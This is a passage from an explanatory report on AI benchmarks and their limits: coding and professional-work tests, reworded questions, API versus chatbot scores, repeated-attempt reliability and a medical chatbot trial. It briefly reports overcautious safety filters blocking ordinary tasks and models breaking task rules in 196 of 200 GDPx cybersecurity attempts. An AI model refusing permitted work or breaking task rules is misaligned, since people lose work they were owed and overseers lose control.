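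One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is identical for now, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of each warning, so the maintainer treated this as a blocking flaw. Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment.

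The scores were far lower than on SWE-Bench Pro. The table combines the June 2026 figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* with those of Lu and colleagues.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

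The stricter grader doesn't account for the whole difference, because the tasks differ too. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks and 51.8% on all 150, with the same grading, so much of the contrast comes from choosing hard tasks. METR's study applied two graders to one set of code changes, which makes it a much cleaner test of the grader's effect, although its models are older. As in other comparisons, the four models rank in the same order on both benchmarks even though their scores differ.

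Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, Grok 4.7's from 47.6% to 28.6%, and Kimi K3's from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models shown for both versions roughly tripled.

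Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. A mergeable change that misses some of the minor criteria earns less than full marks, so the share of the model's changes that meet every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of its changes.

Outsiders cannot check the tasks because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard, including one for a private benchmark, deserves trust without an audit trail showing what reviewers removed and what hidden requirements the tests assume. When tasks are private, such an audit depends on the company that wrote them.

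### Rewording the question

Examinations allow the opposite experiment, with the grading fixed and the question changed. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which altered the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, but it dates from 2024 and the models it tested are long out of date. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a more careful version in July 2026 on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks:

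1. A language model wrote several new versions of each question.
2. A filter dropped versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. Two separate checks, each by a different model, dropped any version whose meaning had changed.
4. Each of 13 models answered every version, on settings that remove random variation.

People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

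Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by no more than five points. GPT-4.1, for example, got 94.0% on the original GSM8K arithmetic questions and an average of 89.7% across the different wordings. But many individual results changed, with some going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which partly cancelled out in the average. On up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. On up to 47%, its results differed between at least two wordings.

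Those two figures overstate how often rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the factual benchmarks also have a "not attempted" category. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions. But it was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, so at most about 16% can have moved between right and wrong. The rest must have moved between wrong and not attempted.

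The bigger weakness is that the models are old or small, with GPT-4.1 the strongest. The limited evidence on newer models suggests they are more stable. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how assistants misuse stored memories about their users. Rewording 50 of its cases changed the failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 68% to 76%, or four cases, for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. But these weren't exam questions, and the totals could hide offsetting changes in individual cases like those Faghih and colleagues found.

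Rewording can also change which model looks best. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the prompts of several benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU, and found that the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, changing words in the prompt made scores collapse almost completely because the models copied the altered words into their programs, which then wouldn't run. That is a real fault in a coding assistant, but it isn't evidence that the models couldn't reason about the problem.

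### Altered medical examinations

Medicine has the most experiments of this kind, and they show that the type of change to a question matters more than whether it was changed at all. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) replaced professional terms with everyday ones, and accuracy barely changed. Inserting false statements lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points for open-source models and by 8.0 points for GPT-4.1 nano. False statements did less harm on MedQA, where Llama 3.1-8B lost one point and Qwen2.5-7B gained two. All of these models are small and cheap.

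Changes to the answer options do more harm. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Reordering the options changed its predictions 59.1% of the time and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points, although the order wouldn't matter to a doctor who knew the answer. Results improved when the researchers ignored the model's written answer and took the option to which it gave the highest probability, which suggests that the written answers understated the model's medical knowledge.

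Questions without a right answer are harder still, and exams in which every question has one don't test how models handle them. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports substantial drops in performance when models had to recognise that none of the options was correct, and significant drops when a question needed several answers. The first result agrees with Bedi and colleagues' "None of the other answers" experiment. Outside medicine, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that models reliably declined questions that left out essential information or cited invented evidence. But every model did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

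Whether the newest models still show these weaknesses depends on how the questions are changed. The best current evidence is Nananukul and Kejriwal's September 2026 test without answer options, in which even the strongest models relied heavily on the multiple-choice format. No comparably recent experiment shows them doing worse when an exam question is simply reworded, and the older results probably exaggerate the problem for current models.

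Such tests may be worth running in medicine even if the drops are small. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a final answer doesn't show whether a model relied on the right evidence, and that clinicians may take a fluent explanation as a sign that it did.

### The same model through a different door

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts straight to a model, but most people use a chatbot on a website or phone. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used fresh accounts, opened a new chat for every question, switched off memory and, where they could, turned off tools such as web search. They submitted matching prompts within seconds of each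 other in case a company updated its model partway through.

Across nine benchmarks, models scored an average of 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbot. All seven systems did worse in the chatbot, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For comparison, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. The gap varied widely between benchmarks, and the chatbot did better on some. The largest gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 19 points, on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

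The two routes also ranked the systems differently. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where the scores all lay between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a benchmark with scores from 12% to 63%. Rankings are least dependable when the leading systems have similar scores, which is when a buyer is most likely to consult them.

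The researchers tried to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour through the API. Adding unofficial online copies of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbot, but only reduced the average accuracy gap (ignoring its direction) from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one case out of eight.

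Wang and colleagues can't be sure that the API and the website use exactly the same model. If a company serves a cheaper version on its website without saying so, part of the gap comes from comparing different models. For six of the benchmarks, the test used a reduced set of 858 especially informative questions, which may make the gaps look larger than they would on the full sets. The test also disabled web search, which real users have and which might well improve their answers. The result is a reason not to treat an API score as a measurement of the chatbot, but the typical gap of three or four points is much smaller than the gaps between performance on exams and at work.

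### Succeeding every time

The last thing to vary is the number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and each attempt is independent of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ attempts succeed}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each independent run succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$, the chance that all $k = 20$ runs succeed is about 0.36, and the chance that at least one succeeds is almost exactly 1. The first figure matters to a company that processes 20 refunds a day, and the second to a mathematician who needs one correct proof.

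The same arithmetic applies to a single job whose $n$ steps must all succeed. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the job succeeds with probability $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is again 0.36. To finish a 20-step job nine times in ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each step.

That calculation is too gloomy if the agent can fix its own mistakes. Say it notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors before moving on. Then

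$$P(\text{job succeeds}) = \big(p + (1-p)\,c\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, each step effectively succeeds 99% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.82 instead of 0.36. For a long job, catching errors can matter more than making slightly fewer of them.

Independence also tends to fail when an agent repeats a task, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent that averages 95% has the same chance on every task, it gets all 20 attempts right on about 36% of tasks. If it always fails the same 5% of tasks, it gets all 20 right on the other 95%. In general, if $p_x$ is the success rate on task $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks,

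$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_x^{\,k}\big] \;\geq\; \big(\mathbb{E}[p_x]\big)^k,$$

so raising the average score to the power $k$ gives the most pessimistic figure possible. Only repeated runs can show how far the truth is above it.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks, from their benchmark Thinkingbox, include changing a booking, updating an insurance claim and giving an employee access to software. The agent follows a written company policy and talks to a simulated customer, who reveals some facts only when asked. A program then checks the company's records, and the agent fails if anything is wrong, missing or changed without reason.

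The table shows three of them. The last two columns are calculations from the published scores.

| Model | Average over single attempts | Tasks solved all 20 times | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% | 46% |

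If all tasks were equally difficult and attempts were independent, Opus 5 would be expected to solve about 0.03% of the tasks on all 20 attempts ($0.665^{20}$), but it solved nearly half of them every time. Kimi K3 is only nine points behind on a single attempt but has little more than a third as many tasks that it solved every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on almost four tasks in five it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A leaderboard of single attempts would hide most of this difference. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. For someone handing over work, a task the agent solves inconsistently can be worse than one it never solves, because a successful trial gives false confidence.

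Some of the variation between runs comes from the test itself, because the simulated customer may phrase its replies differently each time. An agent that fails after an odd reply isn't inconsistent in quite the same sense as one that fails after identical replies. Real customers vary at least as much, though, so the results may be closer to practice than those from a fixed script.

Three attempts are enough to show some of the same pattern. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54.2% of the 48 tasks of one type, and all three right on 31.2%. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents had no task where all three attempts were right, and the best agent got all three right on 11.1% of tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt on this second type, so running it again helped only on the first.

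Estimates from a few runs need care. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a formula that also appears in other agent benchmarks. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ trials, its estimated chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain no failure. An agent with 8 successes in 10 gets $1/45$, or 2.2%, for eight in a row, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. The formula is accurate when averaged over many tasks, since its errors cancel out, but for one task with ten trials it is very noisy. One more success in the ten would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%.

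Examination answers are much more repeatable than this. In the chatbot study, two API runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time, and 98.4% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that misses 5% of an examination therefore mostly misses the same questions each time, while agents on Thinkingbox often fail tasks they have already completed. The business tasks require several actions and a conversation, so two attempts can diverge at many more points.

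Two successful attempts at the same task can still differ in their steps and cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent both are across repeated runs, as well as whether the agent succeeds. An agent that does the same job differently every day is hard to audit, and widely varying costs are hard to budget for.

Failures are also hard to spot. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. The customer would have got a plausible reply, and the log would have shown no error. Someone would have had to compare the records with the company's policy to discover, for example, that a refund had gone to the wrong order. This checking adds to the work of using an agent that succeeds most of the time.

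## Benchmarks that simulate professional work

Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks from substantial pieces of professional work, such as writing a legal brief, surveying rooftops for solar panels or reviewing the records of a company that an investor wants to buy. Scores on these benchmarks seem to contradict each other. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra each met at least half of the difficult requirements on one benchmark, but none scored above 12% on another.

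### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing each one on a real work product from their occupation, such as an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. The model gets a written request with reference files and returns a finished file, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which the model plays a police firearms instructor who has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

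The grading is a blind comparison, which Epoch AI describes:

1. A professional does the task, and so does the model.
2. An expert in the field sees the request and both pieces of work, without knowing which is the model's.
3. The expert ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

The headline score adds wins and ties, so a model whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' would score somewhat above 50%.

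When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, according to *GDPVAL* (2025), an independent walkthrough of the benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who built GDPval at OpenAI, concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". That claim covers only the quality of a file that somebody asked for in writing, while most jobs also involve working out which file to ask for. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks more narrowly, as digital knowledge work.

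Experts who graded the same GDPval comparisons agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks, according to a criticism by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Under30CEO reports. A simple model helps to see how much this matters. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the right answer with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability

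$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.82$. If a model deserves to win a share $w$ of its comparisons, the share it appears to win is

$$m = qw + (1-q)(1-w) \approx 0.176 + 0.648\,w.$$

Unreliable grading pulls every score towards 50%, so it makes weak models look better and strong models look worse. A model that should win 20% of the time would score about 31%, and one that should win 80% of the time would score about 69%. The 47.6% score is already close to 50%, so unreliable grading would have changed it very little. Some of the disagreement between experts is probably a difference in taste, though, where there is no right answer.

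The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, also compares AI work with human work, but with a stricter pass mark. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields that include animation, architecture and game development. The freelancers supplied the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects had taken them about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

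The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old, so it doesn't show how current agents would perform. It can still be usefully compared with the GDPval result from a month earlier, because both benchmarks tested the same generation of models. In the autumn of 2025, those models nearly matched professionals on well-specified office files but failed almost every freelance project.

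### Checking work against a list of requirements

Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis launched the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) in November 2026. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten sectors. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and a second expert in the same job reviewed them. Each task comes with 2 to 45 files, seven on average, and many of the files are drawings, scans, maps or photographs. In one public example, the agent must identify the study area as Nottingham from an unlabelled map, combine building outlines with height and sunlight data, apply the council's screening rules, and write a report ranking the five best council buildings for solar panels.

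The expert who wrote each task also wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, 71 on average, and gave each a weight from 1 to 5. As on FrontierCode, the score on a task is the weighted share of requirements met, but here no single failure reduces it to zero. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades the work as an agent, opening the files, looking at the pages and inspecting the spreadsheet formulas. On 50 tasks that three human experts also graded, it agreed with them on 96.2% of the requirements, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%.

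That is far above the 71% on GDPval, mainly because the graders had much less to decide. An MKA requirement states the expected value or property, so the grader checks whether it is there, while a GDPval expert has to decide which of two reports is better. In MKA, the person who wrote the list of requirements makes most of the judgements. If the writer left out something a client would care about, the graders will still agree on a score that ignores it.

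The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.6%, averaged over the harder requirements only. Before the test, Singh and colleagues ran four previous-generation models and set aside the 6,396 requirements that all four reliably met, which left 7,888. On the full list, Fable 5.2 scored 73.3%. Spider's Web rightly warns in its Polish report *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* that 56.6% is not the share of projects the model completed without mistakes.

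Singh and colleagues also tested how much the tasks depend on vision by removing Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool but leaving its other tools, including the ability to run code. Its score on MKA's harder requirements fell by 5.9 points. The model partly compensated by redrawing the images as patterns of text characters and writing its own image-processing scripts. These methods recovered some of the main measurements from clean engineering drawings, but on photographs and medical scans the score fell by 34 to 72 points in the cases the researchers examined. On GDPval, the model met 88.1% of the weighted requirements with the tool and 88.2% without it, so a high GDPval score doesn't show that a model can read visual material such as a floor plan.

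SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026 as a successor to GDPval. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, finance and law, and allows eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account of the results, reports that 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

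In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files, as a junior employee at the fund would.

According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, Opus 5.5's 12% score is an average over eleven equally weighted fields and three attempts at each task. Some fields give partial credit, while others record only a pass or a fail. News reports generally took the score to mean that the model completed 12% of the tasks, but the actual share could be lower, or higher if the fields the model is good at have more tasks.

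### Why the same models score 12% and 53%

Three models took both November tests. The MKA figures are from Singh and colleagues, and Tamindir reports the GDPx figures.

| Model | MKA, harder requirements | MKA, all requirements | GDPx | Cost per MKA task | Cost per GDPx task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | 12.0% | $10.29 | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | 10.9% | $5.63 | $16.29 |
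| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | 9.6% | $6.03 | $53.99 |

The models' scores differ by a few points within each test but by about 40 points between the two tests, so nearly all of the variation in this table comes from how the tests work.

One difference is whether the agent is given the context or has to find it. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for supplying every detail the model needs. MKA supplies a little less, because the agent has to extract facts from drawings and combine them, but somebody has already picked out the seven or so files that matter. In the GDPx finance task, picking out the files is a large part of the work. Transformer noted that in the GDPval launch results, models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and less well in occupations that depend on inferring what a client wants but hasn't said.

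Missing context can't be the whole reason for the zeros in finance and law. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests banking, consulting and legal work in simulated offices where the agent also has to work across many files. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on it, counting only its first attempt at each task. Ten months later, newer and stronger models scored zero on GDPx's law tasks, so the zeros must be due largely to the particular tasks and their pass marks, and they don't show that agents are incapable of legal work.

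Task length probably matters too, but it is hard to compare. Both November tests allow eight hours, but that is only a limit. On MKA, GPT-6 Astra averaged 18.5 minutes per task and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83. Press reports said an MKA task would take a professional three to eight hours, but that is an overstatement, because Singh and colleagues' figure includes the time an expert spent assembling the files and writing the requirements. Cost gives a rough alternative measure. Opus 5.5 cost five times as much per task on GDPx as on MKA, and Astra cost nine times as much, which suggests that GDPx tasks are longer. Part of the extra cost could come from the harness, since MKA runs every model in the same simple one, while GDPx uses the maker's own where possible, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5. The makers' harnesses should help the models, so a poor harness is unlikely to explain the low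 GDPx scores.

Some models also refuse work because of their safety filters, and a blocked task earns nothing. SemiAnalysis says that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that Astra would come first if those fields were excluded. It also attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters.

The published numbers limit how much the filters can explain. Astra's average of 9.6% over eleven fields means that its field scores add up to $9.6 \times 11 = 105.6$ points. Suppose the filters had cost it every point in the three affected fields, so that all 105.6 points came from the other eight. Its average over those eight would be

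$$\frac{105.6}{8} = 13.2\%,$$

and any points it did earn in the three fields would make the average lower. Since Astra leads once those fields are gone, no model on the list can average more than 13.2% without them. Filters change who comes first, but the scores would be about as low without them.

### Meeting 57% of the requirements and finishing one project in ten

The remaining factor is how the tests give credit. Suppose two systems each attempt ten projects, and every project has 100 equally important requirements. The table shows how many each system met.

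| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 57 |
| System B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 57 |

Systems A and B both score 57% under partial credit, but if only finished projects count, A scores 10% and B scores 50%. A client would find B far more useful, at least if the failures are easy to recognise.

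A system that meets an average of 57% of the requirements per project can have finished at most 57% of the projects, and only if the unfinished ones met no requirements. All 200 MKA tasks contain some of the harder requirements, so Fable 5.2 can have finished at most 56.6% of the tasks by the grader's verdicts, and the real share may be close to zero.

A benchmark that reports both the share of requirements a model meets and the share of tasks on which it meets all of them shows roughly how far apart the two can be. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of input files and 91 tasks in total. The agent has to search chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts, and weigh different people's conflicting demands. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of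 them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. All-or-nothing scores are higher where the tasks are smaller. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about professional documents, the best model met every requirement in 33.4% of attempts, according to Artificial Analysis.

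Singh and colleagues deliberately don't report how many MKA tasks the models completed in full, because with more than 70 requirements per task a single slip by the grader would turn a finished project into a failed one. Their own error figures support the decision. The automatic grader wrongly fails about 2.1% of the requirements that human experts pass. If those errors were independent, a flawless piece of work with 71 requirements would get a perfect grade with probability

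$$(1 - 0.021)^{71} \approx 0.22.$$

About four in five flawless projects would therefore count as failures. In practice, the errors probably cluster on certain kinds of requirement, which would lower that share. The error rate comes mostly from the more heavily weighted requirements.

All-or-nothing grading also fails work for minor misses. About a quarter of MKA's checks concern visual design, according to IT之家's *谷歌联合 Artificial Analysis 推出 MKA 基准测试*, a Chinese article on the launch. A report that fails because of an untidy chart may need five minutes' work before it can go to a client.

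Partial credit has the opposite fault and can be too generous. Nearly 30% of MKA's requirements depend on earlier ones. In the Nottingham task, for example, an agent that identified the wrong city would have ranked the wrong buildings. The scoring formula ignores these dependencies, so its report could still earn points for having the right sections and a neat table. Neither method measures how long a person would need to make the work usable, which is what an employer most wants to know.

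A few benchmarks also check for errors that would make the work dangerous to use. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a test built on 120 private legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication. Benchmarks can also assess how the agent reached its result. In the alignment part of GDPx, the models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts.

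### How fast the scores have risen

GDPval has the longest record. In the year before its release, OpenAI's models went from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35%, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that progress was roughly linear.

After GDPval's release, Artificial Analysis built its own version, GDPval-AA, in which models work as agents with a web browser and a command line. It compares their outputs in blind pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, like those on Arena. The highest rating rose from 1,667 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4) to 1,777 by late April (GPT-5.5) and 1,890 by early June (Claude Opus 4.8). GPT-5.5 was still rated 1,769 in June, so the scale seems to have been fairly stable. If so, the June leader would beat the March leader in about 78% of comparisons.

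Because these ratings compare models with one another, they can't show whether or when models overtook the professionals whose work set the original standard. Gemini 4 Carbon's 88.1% from November isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%, because the newer figure is the share of requirements met and the older one is the share of comparisons won or tied. By November, Artificial Analysis listed GDPval-AA as a legacy test. The benchmark was meant to be close to real work, but it lasted about a year, no longer than many exam-style benchmarks.

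GDPx and MKA are only weeks old, so neither has a trend yet. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months. Four models of the previous generation had already reliably met about 45% of MKA's requirements before the test began, which is a small hint about the pace. If future models do the same with the rest, the headline number will rise quickly, but it will remain unclear how many whole projects they can finish.

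### What a simulated job leaves out

None of these tests includes a client who answers questions. An employee who gets an ambiguous request would normally ask what it means, show a draft and revise it. In MKA's harness, an agent that writes a message without using a tool just gets a prompt to continue. An agent that guesses confidently therefore does better than one that notices an ambiguity and asks about it, although asking would often be more useful at work. As in METR's review of code changes, agents may also score below their ability because they get no feedback.

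The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI output with one person's work on each task. For MKA, the expert who solved the task also wrote the requirements, so that expert's solution should meet nearly all of them. A second expert, working from the same files without seeing the list, might miss many. Students failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld, and we can't assume that professionals would score 100% on MKA. Singh and colleagues give no human score, and the reported GDPx results don't include one either. Without human scores, we can't tell from the 56.6% and 12% figures how far the models are behind people.

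Outsiders can check only part of these benchmarks. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks but not the harness that ran the models. The 200 MKA tasks are private, though ten separate examples are public. For the private tasks, as with FrontierCode, readers have to trust the makers.

The makers of these benchmarks all have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI built GDPval and develops some of the models it ranks, although a rival's model came first in the launch results, which counts in favour of the test. The start-ups behind GDPx sell training data, as does Scale AI, one of the makers of the Remote Labor Index, and a test that AI fails is good advertising for that data. When Google announced MKA, it stressed that Gemini 4 Carbon had come second at about a sixth of the winner's cost.

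As precautions, Google DeepMind used an OpenAI model as the grader, ran every model in a third-party harness, and left the public ranking to Artificial Analysis. But Singh and colleagues also thank two Gemini models, including Carbon, for collaborating on the benchmark's design, the analysis of the results and the writing of the paper. They don't discuss whether this could have favoured Carbon. Carbon's 1.3-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is well within the margin of error, so the order of those two models would be the first result to doubt.

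## Trials and surveys of people using the models

In a simulated job, the model's work goes straight to a grader, whereas in most real jobs a person asks for the work, reads it and decides whether to use it. Researchers can test how people perform with a model by having some do a task with it and others without. In a randomised trial, they assign the model at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model or from how people use it.

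Medicine has several trials of people using the models, though they make up a small part of its research on AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review of more than 500 clinical studies, in which nearly half tested models on examination-style questions and 5% used real clinical data. Even the studies that used real data may not have tested real use, because a researcher can run a model on old hospital records without any doctor or patient seeing its answers.

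### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each with symptoms, some medical history and some irrelevant detail. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

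Participants had to choose one of the five responses and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, without a chatbot, chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Since every chatbot group scored below 34.5% on conditions, those odds imply that the control group named a relevant one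 in at most 48% of cases.

Transcripts of the conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

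The first loss happened because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

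The second loss came when users dropped a right answer the model had mentioned. On average, the models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, and at most half of those users can have kept it. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. At that rate, a model that mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation would get only about half of its users to the right answer, roughly what the control group may have managed without a model.

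Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so the models had more chances to be right if they listed more conditions when working alone.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on those questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario did not track how hard real people found it. Benchmarks such as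 Thinkingbox, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, also replace real people with simulated ones. Business requests may be easier to imitate than worried patients, but that would need testing.

The numbers are out of date, because the participants took part between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger and may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully. Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it's unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would widen.

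### Patients and doctors in clinics

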